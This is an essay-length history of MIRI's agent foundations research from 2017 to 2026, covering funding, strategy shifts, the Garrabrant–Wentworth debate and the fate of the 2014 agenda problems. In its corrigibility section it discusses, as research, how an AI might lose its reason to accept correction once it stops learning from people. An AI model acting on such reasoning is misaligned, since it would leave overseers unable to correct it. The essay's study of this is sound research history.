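In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff said they now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was more likely to come soon. They cited growing investment and AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea.

The same update contains Nate Soares's forecasts for MIRI's public research. The scale runs from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress.

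| Area of the 2014 agenda | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI estimated that the two topics closest to human control had advanced least. When Soares forecast progress for 2017, he considered both how hard it would be and how many hours MIRI would spend on each area, so his low forecasts do not show that the theory had run out of ideas. MIRI was also starting exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017. It wanted to avoid helping others build AGI sooner, and to spare researchers from weighing that risk each time they had a new result.

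Fundraising made a bigger change possible. By December 2017 MIRI had raised about $3.16 million for the year, including one gift of $1.01 million. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.

Nate Soares described the new programme in November 2018 but withheld the technical details. Staff would write software to test their ideas about reasoning. They would also look for a training method whose workings people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Work on embedded agency continued alongside this programme.

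Soares justified both lines of research as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but Soares no longer was by the age of 20, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as "infinity" was in 1700, and that this was dangerous for people who would soon have to aim a powerful optimizer.

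Deconfusion is a reason to value a result that nobody can apply, such as the logical induction criterion, but deconfusion is hard to measure. Soares conceded that the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments and that there was little to demonstrate. Because the work was private, outsiders couldn't check those arguments.

The documented causes of this turn are haste, money and a method that good engineers could contribute to, where MIRI had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Finishing logical induction may also have left some theorists ready for something new, but Soares didn't give this as a reason.

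### The 2020 verdict

The new programme was MIRI's main effort for less than four years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They lost hope partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments.

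It did not end for lack of money. MIRI's spending had grown from $1.73 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million that year.

Soares was writing about the private, software-based research, not agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI had published so little of the failed programme that outsiders could not judge which of Soares's three explanations was right.

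### The team leaves MIRI

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan while supporting its theorists on a smaller scale. At the start of 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priorities. That April, Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, explained that the organization's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long time.

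Deep learning had contributed to both changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected. The median forecast in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers was that AGI was nine years away. The models also made politicians and the public more willing to listen to warnings about human extinction.

At the end of June 2024, Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team left MIRI to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds while MIRI remained its legal sponsor. They decided that a complete separation made more sense.

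A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because MIRI had just over two years of reserves in December 2024, more than it usually had when it asked for donations. One reader of the announcement was also puzzled because a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and this team worked on problems that people might need to solve during a pause. A MIRI employee replied that it was good the research existed, but that the leaders as a group had too little hope in it to keep paying for it.

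The documented cause is a forecast about time, made mainly by two people, and not the failure of any theorem. MIRI's advocacy plausibly also made the team an awkward fit there, since funders who disliked MIRI's political position might still pay for mathematics.

### Independent researchers and their funders

No single institute replaced MIRI as the field's home. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received fairly little funding. Individuals have mostly had to apply for their own grants. PIBBSS and Iliad, two organizations that support theoretical work on AI safety, offer temporary residencies. Alex Altair has run a fellowship called Dovetail. Related theory, such as Nayebi's, also comes from universities.

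Government money is also available. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion from summer 2026, one participant referred mathematicians to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for work on mathematical foundations. The same participant recommended Kosoy's research agenda and a new organization called Resolution, and another suggested the Alignment Research Center.

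The research continued after the team closed, and *Factored Space Models*, *Understanding Trust* and *Condensation* all appeared later. The turn to abstraction was already under way, so the closure did not cause it. Wentworth, who worked outside MIRI, had made his case for abstraction in 2019, and by the end of 2021 Garrabrant was concentrating on it too. Scattered funding may have helped researchers' interests diverge further by letting each choose a separate programme, but this is a guess.

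### What changes when AI can prove theorems

MIRI gave up on the team because AI was advancing too quickly. By 2026 the same advances had begun to help with the mathematics. In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In March, Avigad wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI could prove research-level theorems both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages that a computer can check.

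That month a LessWrong user asked, in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, whether anyone was using current AI for agent foundations. The user hoped that AI could look for insights and explain them to skilled people, as well as prove theorems. The doubts people expressed in that discussion predate the autumn's proofs, so they are weak evidence about the models available now. Already that summer, in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician described academics alarmed by daily news of amateurs getting GPT to prove career-defining theorems. Another participant thought the big breakthroughs were coming from strong professionals who asked language models to prove important results.

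Agent foundations has few conjectures stated precisely enough to prove. One was about stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Lorell settled it with the help of language models, but the proof has so far given people little insight.

Other questions aren't ready for a theorem prover. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* gave the example of logical counterfactuals. They describe situations that can't exist, so somebody first has to do the philosophical work of deciding which properties a good answer should have. The same participant thought that some well-defined problems, such as those about tiling agents, may be too hard because programs vary so much that little can be proved about them in general. A working mathematician agreed.

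Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, was more pessimistic. MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Benson-Tilsen added that it is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one, and doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts that matter. If so, a better prover speeds up only the work that comes after the hardest thinking.

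This may understate how much proofs help people choose definitions. Logical uncertainty was also a vague problem until Garrabrant and colleagues found a criterion from which most of the desired properties followed. A theorist can now ask an AI system whether a candidate definition has the desired consequences, and may get a proof or a counterexample within days. Claude Opus 5's counterexample to a stronger version of Lorell's theorem showed which kind of replacement latent was impossible. The AI doesn't need philosophical insight to help test many definitions quickly, but somebody still has to recognize which one captures the original question.

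AI can also suggest questions. While Levine was writing his survey for mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he has released as a public collection with eight research agendas. The value of these problems depends on whether they preserve what made the original questions relevant to AI, which a prover can't check.

The effect on staffing is also uncertain. The mathematician who started the summer discussion said that senior colleagues were leaving for the leading AI companies, often without having thought about the risk of extinction. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, had gone to OpenAI to work on safety. Mathematicians who fear for their jobs might be easier to recruit into agent foundations, but the field has to compete with the AI companies for them and no longer has its own institute.

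One supporter of the MIRI team argued in 2024 that the field should be kept ready for a time when AI could assist its research. AI can now assist with questions that are stated precisely. The theorists who could state questions this way now mostly work separately, and the companies building AI theorem provers may need the results before the theorists agree on what to prove.

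## Whether the shifts were progress or reframing

In December 2021, Garrabrant and Wentworth argued in the comments under *The Plan* about what the field had been trying to prove. If MIRI had been asking the wrong question, the turn to abstraction was a correction, but if it had been asking Wentworth's question in other terms, its slow progress gave him reason to worry that his own would be slow too.

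### The exchange between Garrabrant and Wentworth

Wentworth complained that MIRI mostly asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees, such as that its goals stay the same when it rewrites itself. He wanted to know how agents in general work, including people, cats, markets and bacteria.

Wentworth's main example was tiling. He saw agents that copy themselves as a simple model of evolution. A theorist could start with exact copies, add small errors to represent mutations, and compare the results with real evolution. MIRI had instead studied formal theories that prove things about other formal theories. He thought nobody would choose these as a model of evolution, or start with agents that act on proofs to learn how the bacterium *E. coli* makes decisions. He expected a general theory to be more useful than MIRI's and easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning already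 provide data about agents.

Garrabrant replied that MIRI had been studying agency in general all along. He argued that anyone interested in a particular kind of agent would have rejected proof-based agents because they look so unlike real ones. MIRI's researchers used these agents because they were possible to prove things about, and the researchers cared little what an agent was made of. He suggested that the topics had changed because the researchers had different skills, and that proofs may have been the most fruitful model for Fallenstein but not for Wentworth or himself. He conceded that early MIRI may have favoured single, unified agents over systems with many loosely connected parts.

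Wentworth accepted that a general theory had always been in the background but denied that finding it had been MIRI's main goal. He considered what each of MIRI's results could explain about a bacterium. He doubted that the work on tiling and proof-based agents or the grain of truth results would apply. He thought the logical induction criterion probably would, but he didn't expect it to add much to what was known from older theorems. *Embedded Agency* came closest to a general theory, though it too had grown out of MIRI's list of problems.

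The bacterium is a hard test for Wentworth's approach too. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he describes taking equations that biologists had fitted to how *E. coli* swims towards food and searching them for a simple set of Bayesian beliefs. The results were extremely unstable because his definition didn't determine which beliefs to look for. He concluded that the obvious definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing.

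### Does self-reference come first?

Later in the exchange, Garrabrant suggested that their real disagreement was about how central self-reference is to agency. He said that people model themselves and bacteria don't, so MIRI might have been studying a narrower class of agents. Wentworth agreed that self-reference would matter a great deal once an AI could improve itself, but he expected it to be much easier to analyze after somebody had worked out the rest of the theory. He acknowledged that the many impossibility theorems in logic and computing are a reason to expect the opposite. He wrote that his own work would have looked a lot more like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the main obstacle.

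They agreed that we could understand a bacterium without fully understanding a person, but not the other way round. A real solution to the tiling problem would therefore have to include much of the general theory, which might not itself solve tiling. This is a reason to begin with the bacterium, but it doesn't show that little work would remain afterwards.

Garrabrant roughly estimated that Wentworth should give MIRI's slow progress at least as much weight as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's exact problem for half as long. MIRI had about four researchers over ten years, so half of that is 20 researcher-years. Slow progress over that much work is not much evidence that a problem is hard.

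Five years later, there is little support for Wentworth's expectation about self-reference. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that nearly everything else in agent foundations was much easier with a workable definition of abstraction, but he gave no example involving self-reference. In 2023 he restated the tiling problem for something like a bacterium. He wanted a mathematical test to run on a physics simulation that would find anything that reliably copies itself. He thought about 80% of this problem was saying what it means for one thing to be a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction. He may be right about bacteria, but the new version leaves out what made the original problem hard. Löb's theorem causes trouble only for an agent that has to decide whether to trust its offspring, which a bacterium doesn't have to do.

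Researchers have made progress on self-reference without a theory of abstraction, as in the 2025 tiling theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport and the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Likewise, the theorems about natural latents use nothing from the theory of self-reference. Nobody has yet solved either problem well enough to learn how much that would help with the other.

### How the theory is supposed to help

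Neither man proposed a way to tell a better question from a renamed one. There are at least four possible signs of progress: researchers solved problems, showed that some problems have no answer as stated, built tools that other people went on to use, or made AI safer, which is why MIRI began the work. The last is the hardest to assess because supporters disagree about how the theory is meant to help.

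Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four routes from the theory to safe AI:

- *Incidental utility*: the theory helps with some safety problems but isn't essential. Wei Dai, for example, thought that research on decision theory could reveal how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI fail.
- *Deconfusion*: people can't make advanced AI safe while they are still confused about agency, and becoming less confused would help even if no exact theory came of it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski have all argued along these lines.
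- *Precise specification*: an exact theory would let people build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning they understand. Demski expects this to be possible at some point.
- *Prediction*: an exact theory would let people work out roughly what any AI will do, even one built by methods that nobody understands.

Precise specification requires only one AI that we can understand, while prediction requires that we can understand all of them. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the prediction route, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was pursuing it. But Wentworth had said explicitly that prediction was his goal. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics adds nothing in principle to the laws of quantum mechanics, but physicists can't predict much of interest about a gas without it.

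This favours Wentworth's side of the exchange. By 2021 his aim differed from the stated aims of MIRI's researchers, so the turn to abstraction was more than a change of vocabulary. The change was also sensible, since companies were building AI by training neural networks, not by applying a theory of agency. But Garrabrant was describing what had guided the researchers' thinking, which may have differed from their stated aims.

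Each route has its critics. One reason Dai gave for leaving decision theory was the worry that the theory might speed up AI more than it helped safety. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that machine learning experiments also reduce confusion. Rohin Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be exact enough. An inexact theory can support conclusions drawn directly from it, but errors build up when those conclusions are used to support others, and getting from a theory of rationality to a safe AI takes several such steps. Dewey thought that even an exact theory might take too many resources to use in a real system.

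Dewey and Shah have been right so far about precise specification, because nobody has built an advanced AI from the theory. The case for deconfusion is better. Before 2016 there was no agreed standard for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and now there is a good one. But this shows only that people are less confused about logical uncertainty. It would support the deconfusion route if being less confused helped somebody make an AI safer, and there is no clear example of that yet.

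### What became of the 2014 problems

The table applies these yardsticks to the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. "Partly solved" means that someone has proved a substantial result that covers only some cases or needs unrealistic assumptions. "Absorbed" means that researchers now mostly treat the problem as part of another one. "Dropped" means that agent foundations researchers largely stopped working on it, even if others continued. Two problems fit none of these labels and are marked "open". The last column gives a judgement about the route by which a solution would most directly help.

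| Problem in 2014 | Outcome by late 2026 | Reason | Tools reused in | Route to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Partly solved | Logical induction meets a good standard, but only in the long run | Decision theory | Deconfusion |
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Partly solved | Reflective oracles make it possible but can't be computed; infra-Bayesian guarantees may be weak | Game theory, multi-agent learning | Precise specification |
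| Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle | Partly solved | Repairs exist for proof-based agents; the 2025 theorem needs strong assumptions | Cooperation between programs | Precise specification |
| Theory of counterfactuals | Partly solved | Several theories handle Newcomb's problem, but none is complete | Tiling | Incidental utility |
| Logical counterfactuals | Open | Nobody knows how to find the graph that functional decision theory needs | – | Deconfusion |
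| Finding what a goal refers to; multi-level models | Absorbed into abstraction | Natural latents show when concepts can be translated, but not how to find them | Condensation | Prediction |
| Accepting correction | Open | MIRI's early proposals failed | – | Precise specification |
| Indifference to being shut down; having little impact; uncertainty about values | Dropped | *Embedded Agency* mostly left them out | – | Precise specification |
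| Modelling the operators; noticing ambiguous instructions | Absorbed into value learning | Developers train AI on human feedback without a full theory | – | Incidental utility |

None of these problems can be called solved without qualification, though logical uncertainty comes closest. Soares's unpublished solution to the original tiling problem can't be counted until others can check it.

Several of the best results show that researchers can't have exactly what they first wanted. A consistent theory can't prove its own soundness. No computable reasoner can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every universal law that its evidence keeps confirming. Some counterfactual questions, such as the one about the received bit, have no clear answer as posed. These results are progress because they rule out approaches on which researchers would otherwise have wasted years, and they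 remain true however the field frames its central question.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is impossible or people just haven't tried hard enough to solve it. Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, partly because MIRI had found it incompatible with maximizing expected utility. He also thought the list of requirements was a collection of tricks with no single idea behind it. When he reread MIRI's results in 2022, he found them unimpressive. As he saw it, people had tried a few fixes that hadn't worked.

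Wentworth found only one real barrier to corrigibility. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, but the reason disappears once it has learned all it can from them. He thought this mostly showed that researchers had made a wrong assumption about what kind of thing the AI is. He now considers it possible that corrigibility is a natural concept. He suggests starting from an AI that builds another AI, knows that it makes mistakes itself, and wants the new AI to allow for them.

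The clearest evidence that the early work had lasting value is that later researchers reused its tools. MIRI introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and ten years later a team mostly at Google used them to define agents that predict themselves. Another 2025 paper repeated the FairBot proof for a new kind of game. Most of the people who reused these tools didn't work at MIRI, so they had no need to defend its earlier choices.

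Absorbing a problem is progress if the new version leads to results that the old one didn't. This happened with the question of what a goal refers to. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein could only ask how an AI might find diamonds in a model of physics that has no term for them. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved conditions under which one model's concepts must be translatable into another's.

For value specification, the new version has so far made the question more precise but has not answered it. Wentworth calls this question the pointers problem. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and nobody has a general method for finding what that variable refers to in reality. For tiling, the new version leaves out part of the problem, as the example of the bacterium shows.

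The move from self-reference to embedded agency was mostly reframing, as Garrabrant said, although it added Goodhart's law and the danger that parts of an agent develop goals of their own. The move to abstraction was more than a reframing because it brought a new aim and new theorems. Most of those theorems concern one part of the 2014 agenda, and the other parts remain about as hard as before.

### Work that does not fit the three stages

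The story of three stages suggests that researchers left each question behind when they took up the next. The evidence from 2025 doesn't support this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey whose reviewers tried to cover the whole field. On the survey's website, Shallow Review lists these numbers of papers under the headings closest to agent foundations:

| Heading | Papers |
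|---|---|
| Agent foundations (including decision theory and abstraction) | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 |
| Corrigibility, other than work listed elsewhere | 9 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's programme) | 6 |
| Tiling agents | 4 |

These counts are rough because the reviewers were not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each heading. Still, people were clearly working on both the old and the new questions in the same year.

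Infra-Bayesianism is the largest exception to the story. It appeared in 2020, when the field was moving from embeddedness to abstraction by Garrabrant's account, but it is a theory of learning and fits neither label well. On 30 November 2021, shortly before *The Plan* came out, Kosoy published a version called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its subtitle, "a formal theory of naturalized induction", uses MIRI's 2014 name for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists a steady run of papers from Kosoy's programme since then, including three in 2026 on predicting sequences. The programme has kept much the same direction through both of the later shifts Garrabrant describes.

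Reflective oracles don't fit either, since researchers returned to them in 2025 after mostly neglecting them for years. Interest in AIXI has revived too, and a group called AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026. The same page lists 2026 posts on logical induction and on agents that can't come to trust themselves, both first-stage topics.

A LessWrong commenter has divided the field by starting point instead. Some researchers begin with an ideal agent such as AIXI and weaken it until it could fit inside the world. Others begin with physical systems, such as an amoeba or a gas, and look for the mathematics of agency in them. This division accounts for the exceptions better. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism start from ideal agents, natural latents start from physical systems, and both kinds of work continue. On this view, a second approach joined the first around 2020.

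Garrabrant's three stages are still a fair description of his interests and, from abstraction onwards, of Wentworth's. Both men were writing about the people they worked with most closely, which helps explain why their history leaves out much of what others were doing.

### Wentworth's forecasts, five years on

Wentworth argued that MIRI's record was weak evidence about his own prospects, and he expected fairly fast progress. In *The Plan* he gave dates that could be checked. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, which engineers could then use to read the concepts inside neural networks. He also expected the field to have a workable paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools, within about five years, or at least to have one himself if others didn't adopt it.

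A year later, he reported that the first forecast had failed. He and a colleague had tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, but it basically didn't work. A more limited calculation went well on a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. He said theory was progressing faster than he had expected and practice more slowly. He called this a possible warning sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, though the difference was still too small to worry him.

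The gap didn't close. Starting in late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. If the latents matched human concepts, an edit might move one person's head without changing anything else. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to consider the project a major mistake.

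For a while, the forecast about a paradigm looked more plausible. In the 2022 update, Wentworth wrote that he, Garrabrant and Christiano had all converged on roughly the same problem by early that year. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's publications he meant, Wentworth said that Garrabrant hadn't published much on it yet and that they had discussed it in person. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years most alignment researchers would be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

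In 2021 he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. By the end of 2024 he had lowered his estimate that things would turn out well to below 50%, and had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a paradigm. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he described the search for the next piece of the theory as "wide open, very exploratory". So by his description, even the weaker version of the forecast, in which he alone would have a workable paradigm, has failed.

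He had also privately guessed that the plan would take about eight years, roughly three to find the main concepts and five to put them into practice. Four years in, he was still looking for the main concepts. This weakens his reason for setting MIRI's record aside, though it doesn't show that he chose the wrong problem. He had said that progress would be fast for someone who aimed directly at a general theory. He did aim at one, and five years of work have produced a few good theorems but no general theory, which is about the pace one would have expected from Garrabrant's comparison.

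Readers of the 2025 update disagreed about how much even those theorems are worth. One guessed that some 10,000 people in history had each added at least as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. Another objected to that figure and ranked Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment third, behind Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. But this second reader doubted that the mathematics was useful and thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had criticized in Aristotle's followers. The reader recommended studying many particular concepts in detail before slowly generalizing.

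### Not quite mathematics, not quite science

Bacon's complaint applies to more than Wentworth's work. Alex Altair of the Dovetail fellowship argues in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) that the field studies something in the real world, but almost entirely by proving theorems, and that its researchers aren't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. In his view, they can't settle by experiment whether a new theory is an improvement, as physicists usually can, and they need their theorems to describe something real, which mathematicians don't.

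People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run, but he sees his work as theoretical. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He thinks existing AI models don't behave in the way he wants to study. He also believes he already has enough information about agents, from his own life and from other researchers, but doesn't yet understand it. He wants to follow the example of the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had a good definition of a computing machine, they could prove important things about computers without checking each result against a physical one.

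The strongest reply to Altair came from a commenter who argued that for every elegant mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number of equally elegant ones don't, and only evidence can distinguish them. We remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal definition. The commenter added that we can already study agents, namely people and current AI models, and asked why a theory of agency that explains nothing about either would apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be just as messy.

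Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The critic answered that the physical theories on such lists are there because people later tested them and threw out the ones that failed. A third reader questioned the Turing example, recalling from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had been trying to answer a question in pure mathematics and that the practical machines came afterwards. Altair had written that Turing wanted to help people build better computers, though he admitted he wasn't very confident of that. If the reader is right, computability theory is a poor example for a field that has to be useful by a deadline.

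Altair also explained that he hadn't meant to rule out all contact with reality. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions were realistic, but after more than three years he still had no theory ready to test. When someone compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test, he replied that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the essay that current models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. If his theory will make predictions about current models, experiments on them could already help him choose between definitions.

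The critic's objection is serious when researchers choose which definitions to prove theorems about, even though Altair is right that proving a theorem doesn't require an experiment. Researchers made that choice each time the field's central question changed. Three of the four yardsticks can't show whether they chose well, because a theory could solve its own problems, expose badly posed ones and supply tools to other theorists while describing nothing that anyone will build.

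Some opinion has moved away from the critic's position since AI became practical. The critic had quoted Ngo, who once argued against the idea that rationality has a simple theory, as momentum does in physics. Ngo replied that the quotation was out of date, and now largely accepts the idea.

One participant offered an example of the kind of test the critic wanted. This person had used ideas from agent foundations to predict that language models would, without special training, do reasonably well at imitating Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which favours simple programs. Apparently the models do, though the participant called the connection "very loose". The result also supports an idea from the 1960s rather than any of the definitions that researchers in the field have proposed since 2014.
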